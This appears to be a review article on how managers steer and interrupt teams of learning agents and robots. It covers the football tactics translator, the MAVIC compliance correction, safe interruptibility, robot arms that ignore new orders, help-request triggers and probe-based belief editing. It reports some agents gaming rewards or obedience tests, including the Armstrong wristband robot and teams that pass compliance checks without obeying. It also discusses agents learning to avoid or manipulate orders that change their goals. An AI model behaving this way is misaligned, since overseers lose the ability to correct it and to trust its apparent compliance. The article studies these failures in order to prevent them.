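With these settings, a player who runs forward has little to gain and may leave a gap that lets the other team score. Sun and colleagues found that teams with this tactic stayed compact and drew a very high share of their matches. This result depended on the combination of settings. When the researchers changed only the setting for conceded goals to 1, the team still scored 2.72 goals a match and won more than half the time.

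### Whether the team obeyed

The main test used six tactics, with 30 instructions for each and ten matches per instruction. Two attacking tactics led to more goals and shots than balanced play, and teams using the more reckless one also conceded more and won less. Counter-attacking teams stayed deeper and left a larger gap between their forwards and defenders. Teams playing tiki-taka, a style built on short passes, had the most possession and made the most passes.

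These patterns are what a football fan would expect and are good evidence that the instructions have an effect, but they don't show how often teams follow them. Sun and colleagues consider it impractical to write rules to check whether a team has carried out such a tactic, so the reader has to judge from match statistics whether the team's play fits the instruction.

Writing a rule to check each command doesn't guarantee that the command will change how the agents play. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to follow 16 commands, each with a test that the game could check automatically. At the end of training, the policy passed every command's test at least 75 percent of the time. The researchers then froze the policy and compared games with the same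 settings except for one command. Ordering heavy units changed the new army from no heavy units to only heavy units. But OFFENSE, which should send the army forward, didn't move it forward at all, and HARASS didn't send workers towards the enemy, although the policy had passed each command's test 79 percent of the time. The policy often passed the test for OFFENSE anyway because the command came up mostly when an army already existed and was about to advance.

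Leenders and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure obedience by issuing different commands in the same situation. The experiments in LCDSP that change one setting at a time come close to this, and they are more convincing than a high pass rate would be. They show that the players respond to the numbers, but they can't show whether the numbers match what a coach meant by a sentence.

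The evidence for that second step is weaker. GPT-4 wrote the 8,600 instructions, about 1,400 for each tactic. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, assigned the correct settings to each instruction, and GPT-4 checked them. Human experts reviewed a random 10 percent, plus any that GPT-4 had sent back. The translator's error therefore measures how closely it agrees with DeepSeek-R1, and none of the instructions came from a coach. The translator was also trained and tested on the same six tactics, so it may mostly have learned to recognise which one a sentence describes. An instruction that fits none of the settings, such as marking a particular opponent, would still produce a full set of numbers, because the translator has no way to reject it.

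On that test, the translator's mean absolute error was 0.671, against 0.751 to 0.992 for three earlier designs. This is probably a total over all ten settings, because each setting runs from 0 to 1 and always answering 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5 per setting. The average error would then be about 0.07 per setting, slightly more than one of the 0.05 steps. Translation took about 0.09 seconds. A version with a larger language model cut the error to 0.629 but took 0.79 seconds, a delay that would matter little to a coach who changes tactics a few times a match.

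General language models could also turn plain-language instructions into settings. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B choose the settings, the teams played in broadly similar ways. The hard part of the system is therefore the policy that responds to the settings, and a manager could replace the model that chooses them without retraining the players.

Other researchers have measured style more directly. Xu and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to play with several agents, and the volunteers voted the researchers' own the most obedient. In *Learning Calibratable Policies Using Programmatic Style-Consistency*, Zhan used small programs to label the style of recorded movements, then trained basketball-playing agents to match requested labels, covering up to 1,024 combinations of styles. In *TacSIm*, Wen, Wang and Wang (2026) built a benchmark for imitating the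 tactics of real Premier League teams. A similar benchmark could give LCDSP a standard that its developers didn't write.

### The price in wins

Sun and colleagues report that their translator matched the requested styles better than the general language models did, but that teams using it won less often than teams using most of those models. Some of this gap comes from following instructions, since a coach who orders the whole team to defend should expect more draws. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent should retreat when told to, even if attacking would win the game. In experiments by Leenders and colleagues, one order for heavy instead of light units turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses.

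A manager needs to know that price before giving an order. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, made it visible for agents in commercial video games. Their reward is

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + Σᵢ θᵢ rᵢ(s, a),

where the first part, for doing the job, never changes, and θᵢ sets how much style i counts. In a combat game, they plotted the win rate against a style score, the share of damage that the agent did in the requested way. As they turned up the weight on hand-to-hand fighting, the win rate fell from nearly 100 percent to 40 percent. The user can pick a point on that curve after training, and the agent switched to a new weapon in under a second when the request changed.

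LCDSP's reward has no fixed part for doing the basic task. The rewards for winning and scoring are adjustable settings, so an instruction can lower the team's reward for winning, and a translation error can lower it by accident. In a business, it would probably be safer if the translator could not change the reward for the basic task. Capobianco and colleagues tested single agents, though, and a team can lose performance in other ways. For instance, the football team's win rate fell to 33 percent when the players were too far apart.

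### When several robots read the same sentence

In LCDSP, one program translates the sentence into a style for the whole team. If each agent interpreted an instruction for itself, agents that see different things could interpret it differently. *ICCO*, whose tests with quadrants of a field were described earlier, addresses this problem. Three simulated robots collect resources on a field of 6.5 by 6.5 metres and try to stop an invader from reaching their base. Each robot sees only what lies within 0.65 metres of it, about 3 percent of the field.

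If the instruction is "Move to Center", a robot with nothing nearby should go at once, while one about to pick up a resource should finish first. Because each robot sees so little, the robots can't tell which of them should guard against the invader in the meantime, and may all go or all stay.

A coordinator, a network that sees the whole field, makes this decision. GPT-4o first turns the sentence into waypoints for each robot. The coordinator combines these with the positions of everything on the field and sends each robot its own short list of numbers, zᵢ. Each robot then chooses its action from its own view and zᵢ, without having to talk to the others. The coordinator and the robots learn together from a reward that adds points for doing the job to points for moving along the waypoints. For example, picking up a resource earns 5 points and hitting the invader earns 4. Training uses random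 waypoints and doesn't involve GPT-4o.

A second training goal encourages the coordinator to send messages that affect the robots' behaviour. A separate network tries to guess the message zᵢ from what the robots see and do afterwards, and training favours messages that it can guess. This discourages the failure that Leenders and colleagues found, because the network can't guess a message that doesn't change behaviour. When the researchers removed this goal, the robots no longer collected resources or defended the base effectively.

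The robots also received four one-sentence instructions: go right, move to the top, gather in the centre, and spread out. Gathering in the centre suits the job, and with that instruction the coordinated team stayed closer to the centre, collected more resources and stopped more invaders than a team without a coordinator whose robots could all see the whole field. The other three instructions work against the job. The team without a coordinator followed them and mostly neglected its work, while the coordinated team still defended the base but collected fewer resources.

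The researchers then tested whether a language model that knew the rules and rewards could replace the coordinator. Over 20 trials, the coordinated team averaged 5.6 pickups, 3.7 deliveries and 10.5 blocked invasions, compared with 5.1, 3.0 and 6.8 for a team that took its waypoints from GPT-4o. Only the difference in defence is clearly larger than the variation between trials. Defence is also where a language model would do worst if it planned only once per instruction, as it did in the earlier tests with sentences, because the invader keeps moving. The researchers conclude that prompting can't replace the coordinator, but a newer or more frequently consulted model might do much better.

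In a demonstration with four-legged robots, the instruction "Go right" gave results similar to those in simulation, but the demonstration included no measurements. A motion-capture system tracked all the robots and objects, and a warehouse would need an equivalent system to give a coordinator the same full view.

The coordinator also decides how strictly to obey, and the manager can't adjust this after training because the reward fixes the balance between doing the job and following the instruction. On an ordinary day, it's convenient for a warehouse robot to finish its pickup before moving, but a manager clearing an area for safety needs it to leave immediately.

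*CoLF* (2026) avoids the need for a coordinator by having one robot lead and the other follow as they push an object together. Each robot uses its own camera and receives the same one-sentence instruction. *CoLF* assumes that the leader correctly identifies the object and the destination, so the robots can act consistently even if the follower is unsure. If the leader misread the instruction, both robots could push the wrong object.

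## Changing the orders while agents are mid-task

In the collection game and the football simulator, the training program gave agents their instructions at the start of an episode and normally kept those instructions unchanged until the end. A manager's orders can come at any time, often when the agents are in the middle of another task. *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method for this situation, MAVIC (Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance). The manager types a sentence such as "don't use the left cutting board". BERT, a language model whose weights stay fixed, turns the sentence into a list of numbers that each agent's policy takes as an extra input.

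The agents choose between macro-actions, which can last many time steps. In the cooking game that Lin and colleagues used, the macro-actions include walking to the tomato and picking it up, chopping a vegetable in three steps, and running the oven for ten. The policy chooses the macro-action, and hand-written code moves the agent. When an order arrives, every agent stops its current macro-action and chooses again with the order as part of its input, so an agent walking to the tomato can turn round at once.

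### Why rewarding obedience is not enough

Cutting an action short is easy. The difficulty is in training, and it comes from value estimates. A value estimate is a prediction of the total reward still to come, and a second network, the critic, learns to make it while the agents practise. Write V(h, c) for the estimate when the agents' history is h and the instruction in force is c, where "no instruction" counts as one possible c. After a macro-action that lasted τ steps and earned reward r, the usual learning rule moves the estimate toward

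r + γ^τ V(h′, c′),

where h′ and c′ are the new history and the new instruction, and γ is the discount.

The obvious way to teach obedience is to fine the agents for disobeying. In the cooking game, an agent loses 50 points when it chooses a macro-action that breaks an order and loses nothing when it obeys. Suppose the next situation is worth 10 if no order is in force and −50 if one is, because the agents are still bad at obeying. An order arrives with probability 0.1, the discount is 0.9, and the current step lasts one time step and earns nothing. The critic learns the average:

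0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50)) = 3.6.

The estimate for the ordinary job alone should be 0.9 × 10 = 9. If orders arrived more than one time in six, the average would be negative, and the agents would learn to avoid a useful place.

The 3.6 is an accurate forecast of the points the agent will receive, but the fine is only there to teach the agents to obey orders and isn't meant to affect how they plan ordinary work. Lin and colleagues call the problem cross-contamination, and it happened in both directions in the experiments. Fines for disobedience lowered the estimates for ordinary work until the agents acted as if the orders were always in force. Large rewards for ordinary work raised the estimates for disobeying until the agents ignored orders.

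### Putting the old value back

Whenever the instruction changes from c to c′, MAVIC adds a correction to the reward:

γ^τ [V(h′, c) − V(h′, c′)].

In the example, the correction is 0.9 × (10 + 50) = 54. The usual learning rule then adds 0.9 × (−50) = −45, and the total is 9. When no order arrives, the total is also 9, so the estimate for ordinary work no longer depends on how often people interrupt it. The same happens in reverse when an order ends. (In one of their formulas for the total return, Lin and colleagues leave out the term that supplies the −45, which would make the target far too high. Their proof includes it, so this is probably a slip, but it matters to anyone who rebuilds the method.)

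A simpler remedy would be to end the calculation when a new order arrives and count no value after that point. The agents' estimates would then leave out most of the biggest reward for a job, which usually comes at the end. If each decision has a 10 percent chance of being interrupted by a new order, the estimate includes only 12 percent of a reward twenty decisions away.

Lin and colleagues tried giving each agent two pairs of networks, one trained only on ordinary work and the other only on work under orders. This did worse than MAVIC. Whenever an order arrived or ended, each critic still used the value from after the switch, so splitting the networks did not stop the contamination.

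An earlier paper, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), derives a correction of nearly the same form for a single agent whose reward changes partway through its work. In its example, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. If the robot maximises its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband, teenagers included, because that earns an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging ages honestly. The correction cancels whatever the robot would gain later from handing out extra wristbands.

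They wanted to stop an agent from manipulating a change in its own goals, and MAVIC's correction has the same benefit. Real managers give orders in response to what they see, so if orders lowered the agents' scores, agents could learn to avoid the situations that prompt them. With the correction, the estimate is 9 whether or not the order comes, so agents gain nothing by provoking or preventing one.

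### What the theorem covers

Lin and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in the combined problem, where instructions change over time, is also optimal for each instruction if that instruction stayed in force forever. In principle, one policy can therefore be optimal for every instruction.

The theorem is about rewards, so it doesn't guarantee obedience. If the penalty for disobeying is small compared with the reward gained by disobeying, the optimal policy disobeys. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues claim that MAVIC's training converges to a policy that is optimal for every instruction. Their results count against this. If it were true, a MAVIC team with no order in force would do at least as well as a team that had never received an order, but in the cooking game it did clearly worse.

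Interrupting one agent can also teach its teammates unsafe behavior. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, both still learning. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when the car behind is very close. The second car learns from these interruptions to follow too closely. When snow falls, Adam can't slow down safely, even though his own car obeys him perfectly.

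El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents which observe only their own actions can pick up such lessons even in very simple games. They propose signalling each interruption to all the agents and excluding the affected experience from training. MAVIC's proof treats the team as a single decision-maker, but in two of its three test environments each agent had its own critic and learned separately. An agent with no order could still pick up habits from times when its teammate was standing still under orders, and MAVIC's correction does not prevent this. The danger ends with training if the team's weights stay fixed afterwards.

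### Cooking, pushing boxes and fetching tools

Lin and colleagues tested MAVIC in three simulated environments. In Overcooked, agents in a small kitchen chop lettuce and tomato, blend them with peas, cook the mixture and deliver it. Delivery earns 200 points and four earlier steps earn 10 each. In box pushing, two robots can each move a small box alone, or move a large box together for a much bigger reward. In the warehouse, a robot arm finds tools and hands them to two wheeled robots, which take them to people doing assembly work.

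The comparison covers four kinds of training. The naive method adds the fines without any correction. The switch method keeps the same instruction, or none, for a whole practice episode, so orders never change mid-episode. The last team trained with no instructions. Base return is the average total reward when nobody gives an order. Compliance is the share of orders that the agents followed when orders arrived at random.

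| Training | Overcooked: base return | Overcooked: compliance | Box pushing: base return | Box pushing: compliance | Warehouse: base return | Warehouse: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIC | 122 | 99% | 288 | 99% or 50% | 439 | 93% |
| Naive | 4 | 93% | 271 | 5% | 359 | 92% |
| Switch | 104 | 99% | 268 | 6% | 454 | 86% |
| No instructions | 152 | – | 290 | – | 474 | – |

The naive team in Overcooked followed 93 percent of its orders, so it would have looked excellent to a manager who checked only compliance, but it never completed a meal. The fines had taught it to avoid the left cutting board and the tomato at all times, which it needed to cook.

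In box pushing, the naive team had the opposite problem and followed 5 percent of its orders. It kept pushing the large box because an order to go to the small boxes meant giving up the 300 points for the large one, and the fine was only 50 per disobedient choice.

It is unclear how well MAVIC did there. Lin and colleagues write that it reached 99 percent compliance, but their results table gives 50 percent. The spread around the 50 percent is tiny, so the robots may have always obeyed one half of the orders and never the other, or only one robot in each pair may have obeyed. Even 50 percent is far better than the 5 or 6 percent of the other methods, but the difference between 50 and 99 percent matters a great deal to a manager.

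The switch method avoids contamination but still has trouble because each order lasts for the whole episode. Agents that start with "don't move" learn to stay where they are, so they never see what that order means anywhere else in the kitchen. Results in Overcooked also varied widely, with an average return of 104 and a standard deviation of 49, because in some training runs the team never learned to cook.

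MAVIC helped least in the warehouse. The orders there set which tool to fetch first, so they only rearrange deliveries that the team would make anyway, and the naive method matched MAVIC's compliance. The switch method had a slightly higher base return than MAVIC, although its compliance varied a lot between runs. MAVIC's correction helps mainly when an order conflicts with the job.

The compliance figures for Overcooked probably overstate how well all the methods make agents follow orders. Most of the orders are bans, such as keeping away from one oven or leaving the delivery to a human partner, and an agent can obey a ban by doing almost anything else. In the games that Leenders and colleagues studied, agents often passed tests of obedience without responding to the order. Lin and colleagues give no compliance figure for the team that trained without instructions, so it is unclear how often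 agents keep to the bans by accident.

### What the control costs

When no order was in force, the MAVIC team earned about 20 percent less than the uninstructed team in Overcooked, 7 percent less in the warehouse and 1 percent less in box pushing. The Overcooked figure is rough because the uninstructed team's results varied considerably between runs.

The kitchen team performs worse all the time, even when the manager gives no orders, whereas in the football experiments a defensive style led to fewer wins while the coach was asking for it. The theorem implies that the kitchen team's loss isn't inherent, so it presumably comes from imperfect training. The agents' networks are small, with layers of 32 units, and one network has to learn the job and dozens of orders together. A larger network might narrow the gap.

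A manager who seldom gives orders may do better with a filter like the one that could close the noisy warehouse stations. During a ban on the left cutting board, the filter would remove "go to the left cutting board" from the agents' list of macro-actions, so they could not disobey. It would have no effect at other times. Lin and colleagues compared MAVIC only with other trained teams, so their results don't show whether it works better than a filter. MAVIC should have the advantage that its agents have practised working around each ban and can divide up the remaining work.

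### Robots that keep going

MAVIC's agents can drop what they're doing because hand-written code controls their movements. Many newer robots lack this code and instead run on a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a language instruction directly into movements and usually learns by imitating demonstrations. These are single robots, but a manager would have to redirect them too.

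*DeRail* (2026) tested robot arms that received a new order after they had started on another. With one leading policy, π0.5, the arm completed the new task 90 percent of the time if the order changed at step 10, 52 percent at step 20 and 34 percent at step 25. On a second set of tasks, success fell from 23 percent for the earliest switches to under 1 percent for the latest. The researchers had deleted any movements left over from the old plan, so those weren't the cause.

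The researchers attribute the problem to what the robot sees. In the demonstrations, a gripper that is already close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it, so the network has learned to continue whatever movement the image suggests. Even after they trained a policy further on the instruction "remain still", it often kept reaching for the object when given that order partway through. *Causeway* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the order influences the movement less and less as the arm nears its target. A penalty for disobedience wouldn't be the cause here, since there are no value estimates for it to distort. But the result is the same for the person in charge, because orders work worst when the robot is about to do the thing they want to prevent.

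*DeRail* describes a partial remedy that doesn't change the policy's weights. At each moment, the program has the policy compute two movements, one for the new order and one for the task that seems to be pulling the arm off course, and then exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose the new target is on the left, but the old task would move the gripper 3 centimetres to the right and the new one would move it 2 centimetres to the right. The new movement is 1 centimetre further left than the old one, and adding four times that difference to it gives a movement of 2 centimetres to the left. For switches in the middle range on the harder tasks, this raised π0.5's success from 5.8 to 54.6 percent. For the latest switches, success reached only 14 percent. The method also needs recorded demonstrations of each task that might interfere.

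Sometimes an agent should finish its current step before following a new order, instead of stopping at once. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a robot working through a list of places to visit finishes the current item, carries out the urgent order, and then resumes the list from wherever it has ended up. Orders can also interrupt other orders, and the robot deals with the latest one first. MAVIC, by contrast, assumes that no new order arrives while one is in force, so it doesn't cover a manager who says "the left board" and a moment later "sorry, the right one".

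Each system builds in one rule, either to finish the current action or to stop at once, but a real workplace needs both. A robot arm passing a tool to another robot should finish, because it may otherwise drop the tool, while a robot about to hit someone should stop immediately. The manager should be able to specify which rule applies to each order.

### Orders that nobody can carry out

Lin and colleagues also tested orders that the agents had not seen in training. Compliance was 99 percent or more for three reworded orders, but the rewording was slight. One was "i will get plate 1", and the training list already included "i'll get plate 1". The result shows that BERT can handle small differences in wording, but it is weak evidence of how the agents would respond to a stranger's phrasing.

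Impossible orders, such as "fly" and "spin around the room", all made the agents choose the same macro-action with high probability. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of language in training. The policy has to pick something from its list of macro-actions, and none of them means "I can't do that". A manager who sees the agents respond promptly to such an order may think they are obeying it.

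*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robots decline bad instructions, distinguishes several kinds. An order may refer to an object that isn't there, break the laws of physics, need an ability the robot lacks, contradict itself, or ask for something that is already done. A person can see at once that an order to fly is wrong. An order to fetch a tool that somebody has already taken is more likely in practice and harder to notice.

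Current robot policies handle such orders no better. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six of them empty, meaningless and impossible instructions in a simulated kitchen. With an empty instruction, all six started moving in every episode, and five often completed an unrequested task. With impossible instructions, two of the policies completed an unrequested task in 61 to 73 percent of episodes.

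Jang and colleagues then tried three ways to keep the robots still. Putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction stopped none of them. The second safeguard compares the movements the policy proposes for the given instruction with those it proposes for an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. It worked on inputs that contained no task for five of the six policies. The third approach was to train a policy further to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. The retrained policy no longer completed tasks on such inputs, although its arm sometimes drifted. But it still started moving when the instruction looked like a real task and was impossible to carry out.

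## Regrouping agents and correcting their beliefs during a task

The maps, style settings and typed orders described so far all work through inputs the agents learned to use in training, and the manager has to notice when to use them. A manager can also change which agents work together, or correct a mistake in how an agent's network represents its surroundings. Researchers proposed ways to do both before 2025, including one in which the team requests help.

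### A team that asks for help

In *HARP*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The researchers presented the system at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025.

During training, an algorithm also sorts the agents into groups. A network gives each agent a weight based on how much it contributes to its group, and agents with below-average weights move to another group. With weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, so the last two agents move. In one battle, this produced a group that guarded the flying medic, a group that drew enemy fire, and a pair of soldiers that switched between the two jobs.

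No single grouping of agents suits every moment of a battle, so HARP lets a person regroup them after training. *M³HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses several rounds of human feedback during training, but that takes up people's time before the team has done any work.

HARP decides when to ask by measuring how much the agents' value estimates differ from each other:

Var = α Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ (qᵢ − mⱼ)² + β (1/k) Σⱼ (Qⱼ − M)²

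Here qᵢ is agent i's estimate, mⱼ is the average estimate in group j, and nⱼ is the number of agents in that group. Qⱼ is the estimate for group j as a whole, M is the average of those group estimates, and k is the number of groups. The designers choose α and β. Suppose the agents in one group have estimates of 4 and 6, and those in the other have 2 and 8, so the spreads within the groups are 1 and 9. If the group estimates are 10 and 6, the spread between groups is 4. With α and β both set to 1, the total is 14. The team asks for help when the total exceeds the largest of ten earlier values in a queue.

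This is a rough guide to when a team needs help. A team whose soldiers are all equally close to defeat has a small spread and won't request help. Some requests will also come when nothing is wrong. If the queue holds the ten latest steps and the spread varies at random, the newest value will be higher than all ten about 9 percent of the time.

### What happens after a request

The published procedure runs as follows.

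1. A display shows the person where the agents are relative to each other and how much health each has left.
2. The person proposes new groups and also supplies actions for the agents.
3. A trained network, the group critic, estimates the value of the proposed groups.
4. If the estimate is higher than for the current groups, the program accepts the proposal. If not, the person sees this and can try again.
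5. The agents carry out the person's actions.

At every other step, each agent takes the action that its own network rates highest.

An ordinary critic reads the agents' states as one long list, so listing the same agents in a different order can change its estimate. That would be a nuisance here, because a group of agents 2 and 5 is the same as a group of agents 5 and 2. The group critic avoids this by treating the team as a graph in which lines connect agents in the same group. Each of its layers calculates

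h′ = σ(Â h W),

where h has one row of numbers per agent, W holds learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The matrix Â has a 1 wherever two agents are in the same group and wherever an agent meets itself, and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying by Â adds up the rows within each group. If three agents have the numbers 3, 5 and 2 and the first two form a group, the result is 8, 8 and 2. Putting all three together gives 10 for each. Sums don't depend on order, so the estimate doesn't either.

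The critic learns by matching the group estimates from the automatic grouping, which may limit how well it judges a person's ideas. In the battle of five marines against six, the automatic grouping put all five agents in one group, so the critic may have had little training on the splits a person would propose.

### Win rates with and without a person

| Battle | Team without help | Team with help |
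|---|---|---|
| 8 marines against 8 | 96.0% | 100% |
| 10 mixed units against 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 65.6% | 100% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 90.6% | 100% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 93.7% | 100% |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 93.7% | 100% |
| Average | 89.9% | 100% |

The largest gain is in the five-against-six battle, where VAST, another method that trains agents in subgroups, won 71.2 percent without any help. The other gains are small. Several of the unaided win rates are consistent with 32 battles (21 wins out of 32 is 65.6 percent), so in three of the rows the person may have turned only two or three defeats into wins.

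The team asked for help at 2.61 percent of steps in the easy battle of eight against eight, and at around 20 percent in the two battles where marines were outnumbered by one, or about ten requests in a 50-step battle. The battle pauses while the person thinks, but a warehouse could not pause ten times in a few minutes.

### Regrouping or taking over

These results don't show that regrouping helps, because the person also chose some of the actions. A person who pulls injured soldiers back at one step in five would probably win more battles however the soldiers were grouped.

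The published procedure gives another reason to doubt the effect of the groups. Each agent's network rates its possible actions before the program loads the groups, and the agent then takes the action with the highest rating. The program uses the groups to calculate group and team values, which training uses to improve the agents. If the procedure works as described, new groups alone would not change any agent's choice, and the person's actions are the only part of the reply that clearly affects the battle.

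Hu and colleagues describe agents gathering in clusters after human help, with healthy units in front and weak ones behind. They attribute this to a clearer division of labour, but direct orders would also produce it. An experiment would separate the two explanations if some helpers could only regroup agents and others could only choose the agents' actions.

The paper calls the helpers non-experts, but it doesn't say who they were, how many took part, or whether they had played StarCraft before. It suggests that the critic's feedback teaches people to propose better groups over time, but reports no measurements of this. HARP is still a useful design for asking a person at selected moments and checking the answer before using it, but the evidence that it lets an untrained manager improve a team by regrouping its agents is weak.

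### Better reasons to ask

Later research on requests for help mostly concerns single agents and has moved away from simple thresholds. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring difficult ground learns to choose, at each decision, whether to continue alone or call its operator. It learns this policy from recorded data, using a model that includes hidden factors such as the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress. HARP's formula includes no such factors. For example, a team's estimates can be very uneven in a battle that is already lost, when no suggestion would make a difference.

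*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) adds a budget, a fixed number of times that a language-model agent may ask for an intervention. The reward for asking is difficult to set, because the agent uses up its requests early if the reward is too large and never asks if it is too small. HARP has no budget, so agents can send a constant stream of requests when a task is difficult. Human attention limits how many of them a person can answer.

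In large teams, answering requests from every agent may be impractical, even when the requests are well timed. To address this, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention* (2025) proposes guiding one chosen agent, in the hope that the effect spreads to the others.

### Editing the network's picture of its surroundings

Regrouping would not help a robot whose network still represents a cleared aisle as blocked. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to correct such a mistake in a network that never learned to take instructions.

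They first train a probe, a small separate network that reads one fact from the policy's internal values. To do this they record those values in many situations where the fact is known, for example whether another car is near a junction. The policy's weights stay fixed. Call the internal values z, the probe p and the correct fact s′. The program then changes z in small steps that bring the probe's answer closer to the truth:

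z ← z − δ ∇L(p(z), s′)

L measures how wrong the probe's answer is, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and δ is the step size. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would make the error grow, but the text describes reducing it.)

Suppose z is the pair of values (0, 1), and the probe's score is twice the first value minus the second. The score is −1, which the probe converts into a 27 percent probability that a car is there. A person knows that there is one. With a step size of 0.5, the first step changes the values to about 0.73 and 0.63 and raises the probability to 70 percent. After more steps the probability is close to 100 percent, and the rest of the policy still decides what to do, now using the edited values.

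Tucker and colleagues tested belief correction on simulated cars that see their own position and the eight cells around them and choose to go or stop. The trained cars collided less than 1 percent of the time. When the researchers blinded one of two cars to its neighbours, 14 percent of trials ended in a collision. When they also corrected the blinded car's internal values at every step, the typical collision rate fell below 1 percent.

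Another test shows that correcting one agent can also help its teammate. A "parent" agent searches a five-by-five grid for a "child" that can't move, and the two exchange messages in a code they developed in training. The child observes its position only once, at the start. When the researchers fed it the wrong corner, it sent misleading messages and the parent never found it. Correcting the internal values of the child's network raised success from 0 to almost 80 percent, without any change to the parent's network or any need to understand the code. When the researchers also hid the grid's obstacles from the parent and corrected both agents, success rose from 0 to 72 percent.

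The corrections in these tests came from the simulator's record of the true state, so no person had to notice that anything was wrong. The method also works only for facts that the network already represents. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* recounts how Bush and colleagues used probes in 2025 to read where an agent planned to push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, then looks for a similar representation of a teammate's destination in a two-agent game. If such representations are common, a manager could correct what one robot expects another to do. Huh and Mohapatra, in *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, use a related method to adjust the internal values of agents that run on language models.

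### Policies that predict named concepts first

The designers of a concept policy decide in advance where the network will represent certain facts, so people don't need a probe to find them after training. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built policies that first predict a list of facts with names people can understand, then use that list to choose an action. Training adds a penalty for wrong predictions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which uses the same idea, gives the total loss as L_RL + λL_C, where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_C is the error in the predicted concepts and λ sets how much that error counts. A person can later overwrite any item on the list, and the policy will act on the new value.

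The researchers used a game of tag in which defenders keep attackers away from a goal. The defenders' concepts were whether an opponent is within tagging range, which opponent to chase, which of three strategies the attackers are using, and the direction and distance of each opponent. A "hard" policy chooses its action from these concepts alone. A "soft" policy predicts only the first three concepts and has an additional channel for information that doesn't correspond to a named concept.

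In simulation, hard policies won 74 to 83 percent of games, while a standard policy without concepts won 16 to 31 percent. The hard policies' win rates were 1 to 8 percentage points higher when a program corrected every wrong concept at every step, but these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The correction mattered much more when the researchers put the policies on real robots, two against two, without further training. The hard policy's win rate fell to 25 percent. It was wrong about which opponent to chase 92 percent of the time, and its typical error in estimating an opponent's direction grew from about 18 degrees to 107. The standard policy won 35 percent of its games, but by driving in circles and tagging constantly. With all concepts corrected, the hard policy won 95 percent of its games, or 19 out of 20.

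| Concepts corrected, hard policy | Wins in simulation | Wins on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| Range, strategy and target | 84% | 20% |
| Range, target, direction and distance | 81% | 60% |
| Direction and distance | 78% | 80% |
| All | 84% | 95% |

The table gives some support to the idea that a partial correction can do harm. Correcting only the opponents' direction and distance gave 80 percent, and adding range and target lowered this to 60. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the extra corrections led to more wrong predictions of the attackers' strategy. Each real-robot figure rests on only 20 games, so this difference of four games could be luck, though the gap between 20 and 95 percent is too large to be.

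It is less clear that a person has a role in this. The correct values came from a function that calculates them from the agent's observations, and direction and distance are simple geometry once a motion-capture system has located every robot. If a short program can calculate them correctly, the designers could permanently replace the part of the network that gets them wrong with that program. Human corrections are more useful when a person knows something the sensors don't detect, such as that an aisle is about to close.

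Overwriting can also steer a team that has made no mistake. When the researchers fixed the strategy concept at "left", the defenders moved left to intercept attackers. When they set the range concept to "within range", the defenders tried to tag far more often. Giving both defenders the same target made them win less often. A warehouse firm whose policy had a concept for "station out of order" could switch it on at ten in the evening to keep vehicles away from the two noisy stations. But the policy would also do whatever else it had learned to do about broken stations, which might include sending a robot to wait for a repair. A separate input for "closed" would be safer, if the firm adds it before training.

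### When a corrected belief changes nothing

A network may store the same fact in more than one place. Tucker and colleagues measured how much information about nearby obstacles the parent's 128 internal values carried. Each half carried about 0.7 units and the whole carried 0.8. If the halves had held different information, the whole would have carried 1.4, so about 0.6 units were duplicated. A probe could learn to read one copy while the policy acts on the other. Editing the first copy would then change the probe's output but not the agent's behaviour.

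Their remedy is to hide a random part of the internal values from the probe during training, so it has to learn from every copy. This often helped the parent that couldn't see obstacles. With the misinformed child, hiding a small share hurt when the correction lasted only a step or two, and hiding more than half helped. In the junction, hiding values made no difference except at 90 percent, where success fell to 94 percent. Someone using the method would need to try several settings on each team.

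Timing matters as well. Correcting the child for more steps always raised success, probably because its memory still carried traces of the wrong position.

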